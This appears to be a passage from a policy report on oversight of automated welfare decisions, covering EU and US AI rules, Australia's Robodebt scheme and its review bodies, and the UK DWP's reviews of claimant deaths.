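The 2026 amendments allow agencies, where strictly necessary, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to test a wider range of AI systems for bias. They also weaken a duty on staff knowledge, requiring agencies to support "AI literacy" among their staff rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

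Four of the five duties listed apply without anyone having to request them. The rights assessment could do the most for people in crisis if it had to cover what happens when someone does not reply, cannot use the website or tells a bot that they want to die. Otherwise an agency could complete the assessment by considering only people who respond as it expects.

### US rules for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office, sets rules for American federal agencies. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights, safety or access to critical services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it decides benefit claims, checks continued eligibility, detects fraud or sets penalties. A system can be high-impact even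 if a human makes the final decision, so the rules avoid the dispute in European law over when a decision is "solely" automated.

Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before launch, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected by a decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the AI.

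The requirements have wide exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, temporary pilots are exempt. The requirements do not cover state agencies or software governed only by human-written rules, so they would not have applied to Idaho's spreadsheet. They also give the public no enforceable rights.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of agencies' own reports, counts 3,611 systems, 445 of them high-impact. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the high-impact systems. They said an appeal process was in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34. They gave no answer for the other 317, though those systems may still have one. The inventory covers 2025 and, according to GovExec (2026), was last updated on 14 April, soon after the deadline, so agencies may have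 added safeguards since. Agencies also classed another 110 systems as not high-impact, although the rules presume that they are.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported 33 AI systems and classed nine as high-impact, but these totals do not show how it classed its phone bot. The definition of high-impact covers actions as well as decisions, and the budget office lists among the risks AI that "silently declines to take an action". When the bot ends a call about a stopped payment, it cuts the caller off from the staff who could restore the money. This is a strong reason to treat the bot as high-impact, although SSA could argue that a bot giving stock answers does not determine anyone's benefit.

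The high-impact label determines whether the safeguards apply. It can also affect what the public learns, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies leave some commercial products off their individual lists unless the products are high-impact. *AI Use by the Government*, an essay on the inventory, argues that agencies apply the label inconsistently and that their descriptions are usually only a sentence long.

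The definition of AI determines whether the rules cover another SSA system. In April 2025 the agency introduced an automated check on changes to bank details, which requires people to prove their identity in person if it detects anomalies. SSA expected this to affect about 5.8 million people. KFF Health News reported that one woman's payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number. She borrowed money from her family and had to travel to an office to prove who she was. The rules presume that the check is high-impact if it uses machine learning but do not apply if it only follows fixed instructions, even though the effect on her would be the same.

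### Emotion recognition from voice and text

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's face, voice or movements. Software that detects panic from the pitch of a caller's voice is therefore emotion recognition. Agencies that use it must already tell callers, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to it from December 2027.

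Software that detects panic in the words of a letter or chat message is not in this class, because the words are not biometric data. The European Commission took this view in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI, although it treats typing rhythm as biometric. A program that transcribes a call and analyses only the transcript is probably outside the class too, but one that also measures tone or pauses falls within it.

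The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. An emotion detector run on both sides of a call could break this ban by analysing the employee's voice. The agency should separate the two voices and analyse only the caller's.

The Act would therefore not require an agency that screens letters for suicide risk to measure how many urgent ones the software misses. The GDPR would still apply, with extra protection for health information, and a program that sent police to someone's home without a human decision might breach Article 22. But the GDPR does not set a minimum share of urgent letters that the software must catch. A person whose letter the software missed would probably never know they had anything to complain about.

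### Crisis protocols for chatbots

New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's law also requires operators to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they made such referrals.

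Neither law is likely to cover a benefits bot. California exempts bots used only for customer service. New York's customer service exemption refers to businesses, so a public agency might not qualify for it. But the New York law applies only to software that sustains a personal relationship with the user, which a bot that answers questions about payment dates does not do. States also have little power to regulate federal agencies such as SSA.

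The exemptions make sense for a shop's returns bot, since few people confide in one, but less sense for a bot that answers people whose income has stopped. If Rosa types that she can't go on, the law requires more of a companion app than of the agency taking money from her.

If these laws were extended to benefits agencies, an agency could comply by showing a crisis number, but a hotline cannot pause Rosa's debt. A law written for public agencies could instead require a warm handover to trained staff, regular tests of the transfer and published figures on how many transfers fail, which would help Rosa even if she did not know about these duties.

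## Ombudsmen, tribunals, auditors and parliaments as outside checks

An agency that breaks its legal duties may not know it, or may know and not disclose it, so outside bodies need to check its conduct. Australia had a free tribunal for benefit disputes, an ombudsman, an audit office, independent courts and a Senate that held inquiries, but Robodebt still ran for more than three years after its full launch. The table compares what such bodies can do.

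| Body | What it can see | What it can order | What it can publish | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | The file of a person who appeals | A new decision for that person | Its reasons, where the law allows | Months, after an internal review |
| Court | The evidence in a case | An end to an unlawful practice | Its judgment | Five months in Deanna Amato's case, which the government settled |
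| Ombudsman | An agency's records and staff | Nothing | Reports and recommendations | At least six months for Australia's aged care tool |
| Audit office | Records, accounts and data | Nothing | Reports to parliament | About eight months after HMRC stopped its Child Benefit checks |
| Parliamentary committee | Witnesses and papers, but seldom Cabinet papers | Nothing, though parliament can change the law | Evidence and reports | Often years after the harm |
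| European data protection authority | Personal data and how software uses it | Fines and bans on using the data | Decisions and reports | Nearly two years after the Dutch benefits office dropped its nationality indicator |

Tribunals and courts can change a decision, but only after someone brings a case. Ombudsmen, auditors and parliamentary committees can examine a whole system without a complaint, but the agency can ignore their recommendations.

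### Rulings that nobody else could read

The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against Robodebt about 210 times, according to Carney, who had himself made some of those rulings as a tribunal member. It heard benefit cases in private and gave its reasons only to the parties. The scheme survived each defeat in the same way:

1. A recipient won, and the tribunal set aside that person's debt.
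2. The department corrected the debt and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which held public hearings and published its rulings.
3. The department went on averaging other people's income. The next recipient, and any lawyer who helped them, had no earlier ruling to cite.

The department never appealed. Carney says this was deliberate, because a public defeat at the second tier would have obliged the department to apply the ruling to everyone, and that the Royal Commission reached the same conclusion. The department had a strong financial reason not to appeal. The government eventually refunded or wrote off A$1.751 billion on about 794,000 debts, an average of about A$2,200 each. If the 210 debts were typical, accepting defeat in every case cost about A$463,000, while one lost appeal could have cost the whole A$1.751 billion.

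Sparing the claimant a second hearing can be a good reason for an agency not to appeal. But if the agency accepts that a calculation is unlawful, it should stop using it.

### One debt in 2,000

Carney estimates that only about 400 of the 794,000 faulty debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. Nobody had labelled the cases, so staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings. They could not do the same for internal reviews, and nobody knows how many people lost at that stage and gave up.

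Recipients had to go through two internal reviews before they could appeal. The law required only the second, but the department had added an earlier one in which the original decision-maker reconsidered the case. The department also delayed or refused to make the formal decision that a person needed in order to appeal, which left people arguing with it indefinitely. In 2022 it replaced the first review with an explanation by a subject expert. Carney worries that people will mistake this for another compulsory stage.

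Some automated steps in Australia cannot be appealed because courts generally treat only the final result of a process as a "decision". For example, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument sorts unemployed people into levels of support, which affects whether they can meet the conditions of their payment. They cannot challenge the result at the tribunal, and the government keeps the formula secret. In May 2026 the government said it would replace the program.

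### What the Ombudsman left out

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate Robodebt without waiting for an appeal. It began soon after newspapers took up the issue and published its report in April 2017. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the office had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, and that it did not use its strong powers to obtain information. The Commission attributed this to a culture of "keeping in with government".

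Officials had misled the ombudsman's office, which partly explains why its report left out the legal question. But the omission did more damage than publishing no report would have done, because ministers could cite the report in the scheme's defence. An ombudsman who cannot settle a legal question can still publish it and ask the agency to produce its legal advice.

The office has since been much more direct. In its reports on jobseeker penalties and on the aged care assessment tool, it openly criticised the agencies responsible.

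### Repairs since the Royal Commission

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can publish anonymised reasons in benefit cases, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended for rulings with wider importance. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, about one for every 40 of the 4,358 social security cases it had finalised by the end of June. The tribunal decides whether to publish, and Carney points out that second-tier hearings in benefit cases are no longer open to the public.

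The tribunal's president can also send an important case to a panel of senior members, the Guidance and Appeals Panel, without waiting for the department to appeal. Other members who are not judges must take the panel's rulings into account, so a department that loses there will find it harder to treat the result as limited to that case.

The tribunal's president must now by law report any systemic issue they see in its cases to the relevant ministers and agencies and to the Administrative Review Council, an expert advisory body that the government revived in 2024. An agency that receives a referral has three months to tell the council what it has done, and the tribunal and the council must both cover referrals in their annual reports. The council can hold its own inquiry but cannot order an agency to change anything.

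The Oversight Legislation Amendment Act 2025 now requires agency heads and their staff to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and gives investigators more access to agency records. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reported that this includes remote access, such as through a user account and password. An investigator could then look at debts directly instead of relying on officials to describe them. The Royal Commission also wanted the Ombudsman to keep a log of its communications with an agency under investigation, which would make quiet pressure over a report easier to trace.

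These powers would have helped against officials who hid information, but they do not require an ombudsman to publish doubts about a scheme's legality. Carney questions whether new powers will be enough, given that the office did not use the ones it already had.

### Carney's stress test

To test the reforms, Carney imagines a future government launching another Robodebt that is lawful but otherwise identical. A court could not simply declare this scheme unlawful, so the other checks would have to work. Carney asks four questions about it.

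People would probably not know how the scheme worked. The new privacy rules require agencies to disclose that they use automation but not how it works. A freedom of information request could confirm that an agency used it, but someone would first have to suspect it. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's call to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so anything that appeared only in a Cabinet submission would stay hidden.

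People could get a review, and Carney thinks the reforms have largely stopped the government from manipulating the process. But people would still have to ask for an internal review first, and most would probably not get that far.

The new referral power might allow one person's win to help everyone else. Carney considers this a large improvement on the old tribunal and on Britain, where feedback from individual cases is said to be almost non-existent.

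Nothing guarantees that an agency will fix a fault after an outside body finds it. Australian officials acted fairly promptly on one recent tribunal ruling, but the British government decided that rebuilding Universal Credit to cope better with irregular paydays would cost too much.

The biggest problem with these checks is that they are slow. The benefits agency gives itself 49 days for an internal review, and a department has three months to respond to a referral. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 letters a week, the agency would send about 400,000 letters in those 20 or so weeks. The tribunal would need further time to hear the case.

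The stress test is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how officials would behave under a new scandal. But recent events support Carney's doubts about the tribunal as a warning system, since it did not detect the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments.

### Income apportionment, the first referral

The first real test of the referral power concerned wages that fell across two benefit fortnights. Employers and the benefits agency often start their fortnights on different days, so the agency has to decide which wages belong to which fortnight, and its systems did this incorrectly for years.

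Suppose a shop worker works every other pay fortnight and earns A$600 each time, all of it in the first week. The first week of each pay fortnight falls in one benefit fortnight and the second week falls in the next. Under the simplified income test used earlier, she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above A$150.

- If the whole A$600 counts in the fortnight when she earned it, her benefit falls by (600 − 150) × 50% = A$225.
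- If the agency splits the wages evenly, it falls by (300 − 150) × 50% = A$75 in each fortnight, or A$150 in total.
- The agency has overpaid her by A$75. Over 13 such pay fortnights in a year, this comes to A$975, which it may later claim back.

Other patterns of work would leave her underpaid. Carney puts the total at 100,000 or more wrong payments in both directions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on apportionment in August 2023. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on how the law should apply, and the agencies suspended recovery of the affected debts. On 16 December 2024, two months after the new tribunal opened, its president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, referred apportionment to the Administrative Review Council, the first systemic issue referred to it. On 31 March 2025 the council declined to investigate.

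The Federal Court later interpreted the law differently from the tribunal panel, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed an appeal against the Federal Court's decision. An official who knows when someone received their wages but cannot establish when they earned them should count the wages in the fortnight they arrived. Parliament had already passed a retrospective law in 2025, with a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary.

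The president referred the issue quickly, but Carney thinks it will be harder to get departments and ministers to act promptly on a referral. The courts and Parliament settled this issue without an inquiry by the council, so nobody yet knows whether a referral can make a reluctant agency change its software.

### The missing law on automated decisions

The government has not finished implementing two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. One was for a single set of legal rules on automation in government services. People would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how the automation works, and outside experts could inspect the algorithms and the rules they apply. The other was for a new or existing body with the power to examine automated systems, both for technical faults and for whether they treat people fairly and are easy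 to use. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" both, which has made delay easier to defend.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions. Carney criticises the consultation paper for including almost nothing about who would monitor agencies and enforce the rules. The government then shelved its separate plan for a law on high-risk AI. It set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but the institute's enforcement powers are unclear.

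In July 2026 the government made a new commitment that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. This was one of five AI safety priorities reported in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The announcement did not settle whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Independent MP Kate Chaney welcomed it but said the framework "must be mandatory", in her *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026).

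Parliament has continued to authorise more automation. It gave little or no debate to most of the earlier federal provisions it passed to let computers make decisions. In August 2026 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme that allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or forming a judgement. In a June statement, the University of Technology Sydney called this a "radical change" and warned that the bill also weakened many of the usual protections (UTS, 2026). The government said that human officials would keep an important role, that people would keep their right to a review, and that it would notify people when a computer had made the decision.

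### Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole government, with openness about where agencies use automation, human override of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The bill grew out of her policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), published six months earlier. The table sets out the paper's proposals, its account of the existing rules, and how each proposal might have affected Robodebt. The bill may differ from the paper in detail.

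| Proposal | Rules in March 2026 | Likely effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A public register of automated systems | Internal registers, for AI only | Small, since the public soon knew that the scheme existed |
| Published details of how each system works, with test results | None | Large, because outsiders could have seen the averaging |
| Notice and a meaningful explanation for each person affected | A duty to explain, but not to say that a computer decided | Recipients could have seen why the sum was wrong |
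| A risk assessment before launch | For AI only | Uncertain, since officials hid the legal problem |
| A person who checks high-risk decisions and can override them | A responsible official for each use of AI | An officer would have had to look at the evidence |
| Regular testing and a way to report problems | For AI only | Staff warnings might have reached someone who would act |
| A quick internal review, then a tribunal that can remake the decision | External review of some decisions | Useful to the few people who appealed |
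| An independent body to enforce the framework | The Ombudsman's general powers and limited resources | Someone could have examined the scheme without waiting for a complaint |

The existing AI policy covers neither Robodebt's averaging nor the aged care tool, because both follow fixed rules. Chaney's framework would cover both.

Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the Ombudsman would oversee the public register. According to a machine-written summary of the bill in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament, the Ombudsman could also audit systems, and agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The summary may contain errors.

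The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that groups representing older and disabled people have called for similar safeguards. Chaney also cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but it covered only 761 people in one Perth electorate who chose to reply.

Chaney's paper proposes applying the strictest safeguards only to high-risk systems, to limit the burden on agencies. Carney argues that this does not work for benefits, because the apportionment errors built up over years and affected a great many people, even though an error of A$75 in a fortnight looks like a low risk. The paper would also allow some secrecy to protect commercial information or stop people gaming a system. Carney would allow none in welfare, and says the government should build its own software if no supplier will sell on those terms.

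The government was unlikely to support the bill, and a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said in September that her department was still consulting. By late November the bill was still before Parliament, with no recorded votes, and the government had not introduced its own bill.

### Regulators and auditors in Europe

Some European regulators can already stop a system. Under the GDPR, the Dutch Data Protection Authority can fine a public body or ban it from using personal data in a particular way. In 2018 it told the tax authority to stop using citizens' national identification numbers in the VAT numbers of sole traders. The ban applied from January 2020, which gave the tax authority about a year to prepare. The tax authority issued new VAT numbers to more than a million people.

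In the childcare benefits scandal, the data protection authority acted long after most of the damage was done. It published its finding on nationality in 2020 and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. It could act against the unlawful use of parents' nationality, but its powers did not cover the all-or-nothing rule that produced their debts.

Since 2023 the same authority has had a department that coordinates Dutch regulators' oversight of algorithms and reports on the risks algorithms pose. In one case, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a program to choose students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. DUO stopped using it in 2023 after journalists reported that students with a migration background were far more likely to face accusations. In 2024 the authority found the method discriminatory, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more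 than 10,000 students. The authority's finding supported the case for repaying people who had never appealed.

Audit offices cannot halt a system, but a good report can be hard to ignore. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that a model the city used to select welfare recipients for fraud checks could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it later that year. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

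Britain's National Audit Office can get data that an agency would not otherwise publish, such as HMRC's weekly figures for Child Benefit enquiries and calls. Its report let Parliament and the public see what had gone wrong, but it came out in June 2026, and the families had needed someone to intervene in October 2025. By the time it was published, HMRC had restarted the checks on a smaller scale.

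### Better appeals, an auditor or a different budget

People who want to prevent another Robodebt disagree about where to focus. Those who favour individual appeals can point out that two people with lawyers, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, ended the scheme in less than a year, which ministers, officials and the Ombudsman had failed to do in three. An appeal also examines one person's circumstances, which an audit of the software may miss. Better funding for legal aid would allow more such cases, and the Royal Commission recommended that the government take this work into account when it next reviewed legal aid funding. But ten times as many appeals would still have brought only one Robodebt debt in 200 to the tribunal. Many of those left out would have been too ill, frightened or exhausted to appeal.

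A standing technical auditor could act on its own initiative. The legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, whose proposal Carney considers the most promising so far, want a body that reviews individual cases and continually monitors whether systems work properly. With access to the files, it could have repeated the comparison in which officials found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those worked out by hand. If it could also halt a system, the agency could not keep using that system while disputing the result.

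The Ombudsman's record is the main reason for doubt. An auditor whose budget depends on ministers may also avoid confronting them, and one that checks software only against the agency's own reading of the law will miss an unlawful rule. If an auditor wrongly halts the software, the agency may lose money or delay payments.

The third camp would start with the budget. In an analysis that Carney discusses, Jacob Priergaard argues that the department delivering benefits could not change welfare policy, so it had to find savings mainly through cheaper service and tougher compliance, and Robodebt offered both. If the government changed how it sets savings targets, officials might never propose such a scheme, and no claimant would have to fight it. The Royal Commission recommended that new proposals include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, and that agencies document the assumptions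 behind promised savings. Priergaard says these changes leave the pressure to find savings in place.

Changing the budget rules is also the hardest reform to enforce from outside. Governments prepare large savings measures in secret, so Carney doubts that they will consult claimants first. Carney suggests launching such measures as trials, with the finance department accepting in advance that the savings may shrink. A minister who has already announced billions in savings will find that difficult, and trials do not help people whom an existing system has harmed.

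An auditor seems the best single addition for Australia, because it could have caught Robodebt without waiting for a complaint or for the finance department to change its mind. The auditor would need its own lawyers, a budget that ministers could not easily cut, and a duty to publish any serious doubt about a system's legality within a fixed time, even if the agency disagreed. If it could also halt new debts for a few weeks, subject to a quick appeal to a court, it would have time to determine whether the system was legal before the agency sent another 20,000 letters.

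## Investigating deaths and serious harm

An auditor who samples an agency's decisions may find a wrong debt without learning that the person asked to pay it has died. A death soon after a stopped payment or a debt letter can be a sign that many others are in danger. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reviews some of these deaths and publishes summaries of what it learns.

### Why agencies do not hear about deaths

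An agency usually finds out that a claimant has died, because it has to stop paying them, but it may never find out how. Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained, or that happen in state detention, according to *Written evidence to the Work and Pensions Select Committee inquiry* by Teague, who was then chief coroner. Coroners do not automatically report claimants' deaths to DWP. If someone dies of heart disease after months without money for heating, there will probably be no inquest.

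In September 2026 Neil Couling of DWP told the Work and Pensions Committee that there are about 36,000 inquests a year and that coroners had asked the department for evidence in 12 of them the year before. He took this to mean that few inquests involve DWP. But a coroner has little reason to ask unless someone mentions a problem with benefits. Relatives may not know about a debt letter that the person who died had hidden, and some people have no relatives to complain for them.

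Debbie Abrahams, the committee's chair, asked why coroners should not report every claimant's death. Gail Allsopp, DWP's chief medical adviser, replied that the department deals with more than 20 million people a year, many of whom will die for reasons unrelated to it. A list of all the deaths would be of little use, but an agency could pick out those that followed a stopped payment, a penalty or a new debt.

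Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's payments under one rule, and 30 of them die within six months. Among 10,000 similar people whose payments continued, 18 die. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The comparison is a good reason to read the 30 files, though it does not prove that the rule caused any of the deaths.

An agency can also know about deaths and fail to look for a pattern. The Robodebt inquiry found that Australian officials responded to suicides by reviewing individual cases but not the scheme.

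### How DWP reviews a case

DWP calls its investigations internal process reviews. DWP's *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24* explains how they work:

1. An employee refers the case. Relatives, MPs and charities can tell DWP about a death but cannot refer it for review themselves.
2. DWP decides whether the case qualifies. Someone must have died, come to serious harm or apparently attempted suicide, and there must be a suggestion that the department may have contributed. DWP also reviews any case in which it is formally involved in an inquest or an outside body asks it to join a review, even if nobody has blamed it.
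3. An investigator reads the records, talks to staff and examines all of the person's dealings with DWP.
4. The managers of the benefit discuss the findings and agree on what to change.

After that, directors look at the reviews every quarter for common themes, according to DWP's *Serious Case Panel minutes* (2025).

Because a family cannot allege an error it does not know about, the second step can prevent the review that might find it. DWP told Abrahams that it had turned down 22 of the 75 referrals it received in 2023-24, most often because nobody had suggested that the department was at fault.

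The reviews mainly check whether staff followed the department's processes, so they may find nothing wrong when staff correctly follow a harmful process. Investigators sometimes go further. In one case they found that DWP had no instructions to check on vulnerable people before their payment vouchers expired.

DWP completed 87 reviews in 2023-24, including some that it had accepted in earlier years. It found something to learn in 68 of them and agreed on 182 actions. At least five of the published summaries describe cases where staff had not followed the guidance on stopping or suspending payments. Another describes a case where the computer system had taken wrong deductions from a person's Universal Credit. DWP said that work to make deductions accurate was "ongoing", but did not say how many other people had lost money in the same way.

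### The number of reviews

The published figures count different things:

| Period | Reviews | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 | Deaths |
| 2017 | 29 | Deaths |
| 2018 | 18 | Deaths |
| July 2019 to June 2020 | 43 | Deaths |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 59 | Deaths |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 38 | Deaths |
| 2023-24 | 53 | 40 deaths and 13 cases of serious harm |
| 2024-25 | 59 | Deaths |
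| 2025-26 | 166 | All reviews, 71 of them prompted by outside reviews |

The Disability News Service obtained the figures up to 2022 through freedom of information requests, and Disability Rights UK reported them. *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns* (Dunton, 2025) gives the number of deaths reviewed in 2024-25. The minister, Stephen Timms, gave the committee the latest total.

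The number of reviews can rise without a rise in deaths. DWP said it had widened its criteria at some point before 2022, and Timms attributed the latest increase to greater awareness among staff. If he is right, a fall in reviews would not show that deaths had fallen either. John Milne, a member of the committee, suggested watching for problems that recur from one year's reviews to the next. This would be a better test of whether DWP is learning from them.

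### The Serious Case Panel

The Serious Case Panel is a group of senior DWP officials who discuss problems that the reviews have in common. Its chair is a non-executive director, who sits on the department's board but does not run any of its services. DWP's *Minutes of the Serious Case Panel* (2026) list the department's top official, five directors general and the chief medical adviser among those who met in February 2026. The Independent Case Examiner, who reviews complaints about DWP, sent apologies, and nobody attended on behalf of claimants or bereaved families.

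These officials can change things. At that meeting they heard that DWP had finished rewriting its letters about overpayments, which now cover what the person can afford to repay. Other problems have taken longer. The panel discussed the danger of paying a vulnerable person a large sum in arrears in January 2025, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, when DWP was still reviewing its guidance. The panel also agreed to "explore" how to measure whether its actions work.

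The officials on the panel are also responsible for the services they discuss. Stewart, a campaigning researcher, has proposed an independent advisory panel on deaths related to DWP.

### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

An inquest establishes who died, and when, where and how, but does not decide whether anyone is legally liable. If the evidence reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation that could reduce that risk. The coroner cannot order the recipient to act, but the recipient must reply within 56 days, saying what it will do and by when, or explaining why it will do nothing.

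Timms told the committee that there had been 13 of these reports since 2014, or about one a year. That count is a poor guide to the number of deaths in which DWP played a part, because a coroner may not know about a benefit problem or may accept that the department is already fixing it.

### Errol Graham and Jodey Whiting

Errol Graham had a history of severe depression. In 2017 he missed an assessment for his sickness benefit. DWP tried to phone him and sent staff to his home twice, but he did not answer. It then stopped his benefit without contacting his doctor or family. His housing benefit stopped too. He starved, and bailiffs who had come to evict him found his body in June 2018.

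The home visits were supposed to protect people like Graham, but under the rules DWP could stop their benefits after two unanswered visits. Each failed attempt to reach him should have worried the department more. The coroner decided not to write a report on preventing future deaths because DWP said it was already reviewing its safeguards. In 2021 the High Court rejected a claim that the department's policy was unlawful.

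Unlike Graham, Jodey Whiting had told DWP about her suicidal thoughts and asked for an assessment at home, but DWP did not arrange one. In January 2017 she missed an appointment while she was ill, the department stopped her benefit, and she died by suicide the following month. The Independent Case Examiner found that DWP had failed five times to follow its own safeguarding rules.

The first inquest into Whiting's death lasted less than an hour and did not examine the department's part in it. Her mother, Joy Dove, campaigned for a second inquest, and the Court of Appeal ordered one in 2023. In June 2025, more than eight years after the death, the second coroner found that the wrongful withdrawal of Whiting's benefits had contributed to it, a finding that would not be on the official record if Dove had not gone to court.

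### The 2025 safeguarding inquiry

Deaths like these led the Work and Pensions Committee to investigate how DWP protects vulnerable claimants. In its May 2025 report, the committee called the department's safeguarding "deficient". It counted about 240 reviews since 2020-21 but said the "true scale" of deaths and serious harm was unknown, according to The Independent.

Abrahams told the House of Commons that the report's main recommendation was a statutory duty on DWP to safeguard claimants (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The department would have to refer people at risk to bodies that can protect them, such as councils. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee calls for statutory duty on DWP to safeguard vulnerable claimants*, the committee also wanted a more systematic record of serious harm to claimants, and wanted the chief medical adviser's team to assess the possible health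 effects of every significant new policy.

The government accepted four of the 21 recommendations. In December 2025 McFadden, then work and pensions secretary, said the department "remains open to" a statutory duty to refer safeguarding concerns but would first make its internal approach "robust" and consistent. In September 2026 Timms still expected to publish the promised safeguarding policy by the end of the year.

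McFadden's order of work has some merit, since safeguarding boards already reject some of DWP's referrals as incomplete. A duty to refer would produce more bad referrals if staff did not know how to make them properly. But Parliament could pass the law now and set a later date for it to take effect, which would give the department a deadline.

Even then, a duty to refer would not make DWP investigate more deaths or reconsider a harmful policy. In June 2026 Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told the Work and Pensions Committee that DWP was focusing on responding to people at risk and paying less attention to how its own policies create the risk. The government did not take up an earlier committee's request for a study of the harm done by sanctions, which cut the benefits of people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements.

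### What can be said about cause

Suicide rarely has a single cause. A coroner can find that something contributed to a death if it probably did so more than minimally, so an inquest can recognise a stopped benefit as a contributing factor alongside illness, pain or debt. DWP's own reviews do not try to establish cause. According to Big Issue's *'Dangerous' DWP needs 'deep-rooted change' to stop benefit claimants from dying*, DWP made 28 errors in handling Philippa Day's case before her death, but the number alone does not establish which of them contributed to it.

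Death rates among claimants can be misleading too. Abrahams said that people in the support group of Employment and Support Allowance, an older sickness benefit, are six times more likely to die than the working-age population. People are in that group because they are seriously ill or disabled, so their death rate would be high even if DWP treated them perfectly.

*First, do no harm* (Barr and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of a benefits policy on suicide. Between 2010 and 2013, DWP reassessed just over a million people in England who were receiving sickness and disability benefits, at a pace that varied from place to place. The study compared 149 local authority areas to see whether suicides rose faster where DWP had reassessed more people, after adjusting for earlier conditions and economic trends. It found about six additional suicides for every 10,000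 people reassessed (95% confidence interval: two to nine).

The researchers estimate that this amounts to about 590 additional suicides over the whole programme. The interval implies a range from about 200 to over 900. Across 149 areas, 590 deaths is about four per area over the whole period, too few for any local coroner to notice a pattern.

The study's main weakness is that it compared areas rather than individuals, so the researchers did not know whether those who died had been reassessed. Other changes in the same areas at the same time, such as cuts to local services, may have affected the result despite the adjustments. The result is a serious warning about the policy, but it cannot show that reassessment caused any particular death.

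Data on individuals can partly solve this problem. *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit* (Wickham and colleagues, 2020) used a survey that had followed about 52,000 working-age people over several years. After Universal Credit reached an area, the share of people with psychological distress rose by 6.6 percentage points more among unemployed people there than among people unlikely to be affected. The study measured distress, not suicide, and did not record who had claimed the new benefit.

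A stronger study would link death records to benefit files, so that researchers could compare people whose payments stopped in a given month with similar people whose payments continued. DWP already holds the benefit files, and linking them to death records would also let it find the deaths that its reviews now miss.

### What a sound review needs

Investigators should not work for the managers whose decisions they examine. They need access to all records, the right to question staff, and the freedom to publish without a minister's permission. DWP's reviews do not meet these standards. In early 2026 the department obtained ministerial approval before publishing its summaries for 2020 to 2022.

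Once investigators find a fault, they should look for everyone else it may have affected, starting with people who are still alive. After Graham's death, for example, DWP could have listed everyone whose benefit it had stopped after unanswered visits and sent someone to find them. This search should start within days, because the full review may take months.

The agency also has to keep its software's records. Suppose a man writes a desperate message in his online journal, nobody replies and he dies. The investigator needs to know what score the detector gave the message, what the threshold was that day and whether a flag appeared on anyone's screen. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the software or an employee missed the message. The agency also has to keep letters, recordings of calls to a bot, and the version of the rules used to calculate a debt. As soon as it learns of a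 death, it should stop any automatic deletion of that person's records.

Relatives should know that a review is taking place and be able to correct it. They may know that the person had stopped opening letters, or had tried to phone and given up. Joy Dove has asked to see DWP's review of her daughter's case. According to DWP (2025), the Serious Case Panel approved a way of considering such requests in October 2025. Eleven months later, Timms had still not decided on hers. He was worried about setting a precedent that could cause harm in other cases.

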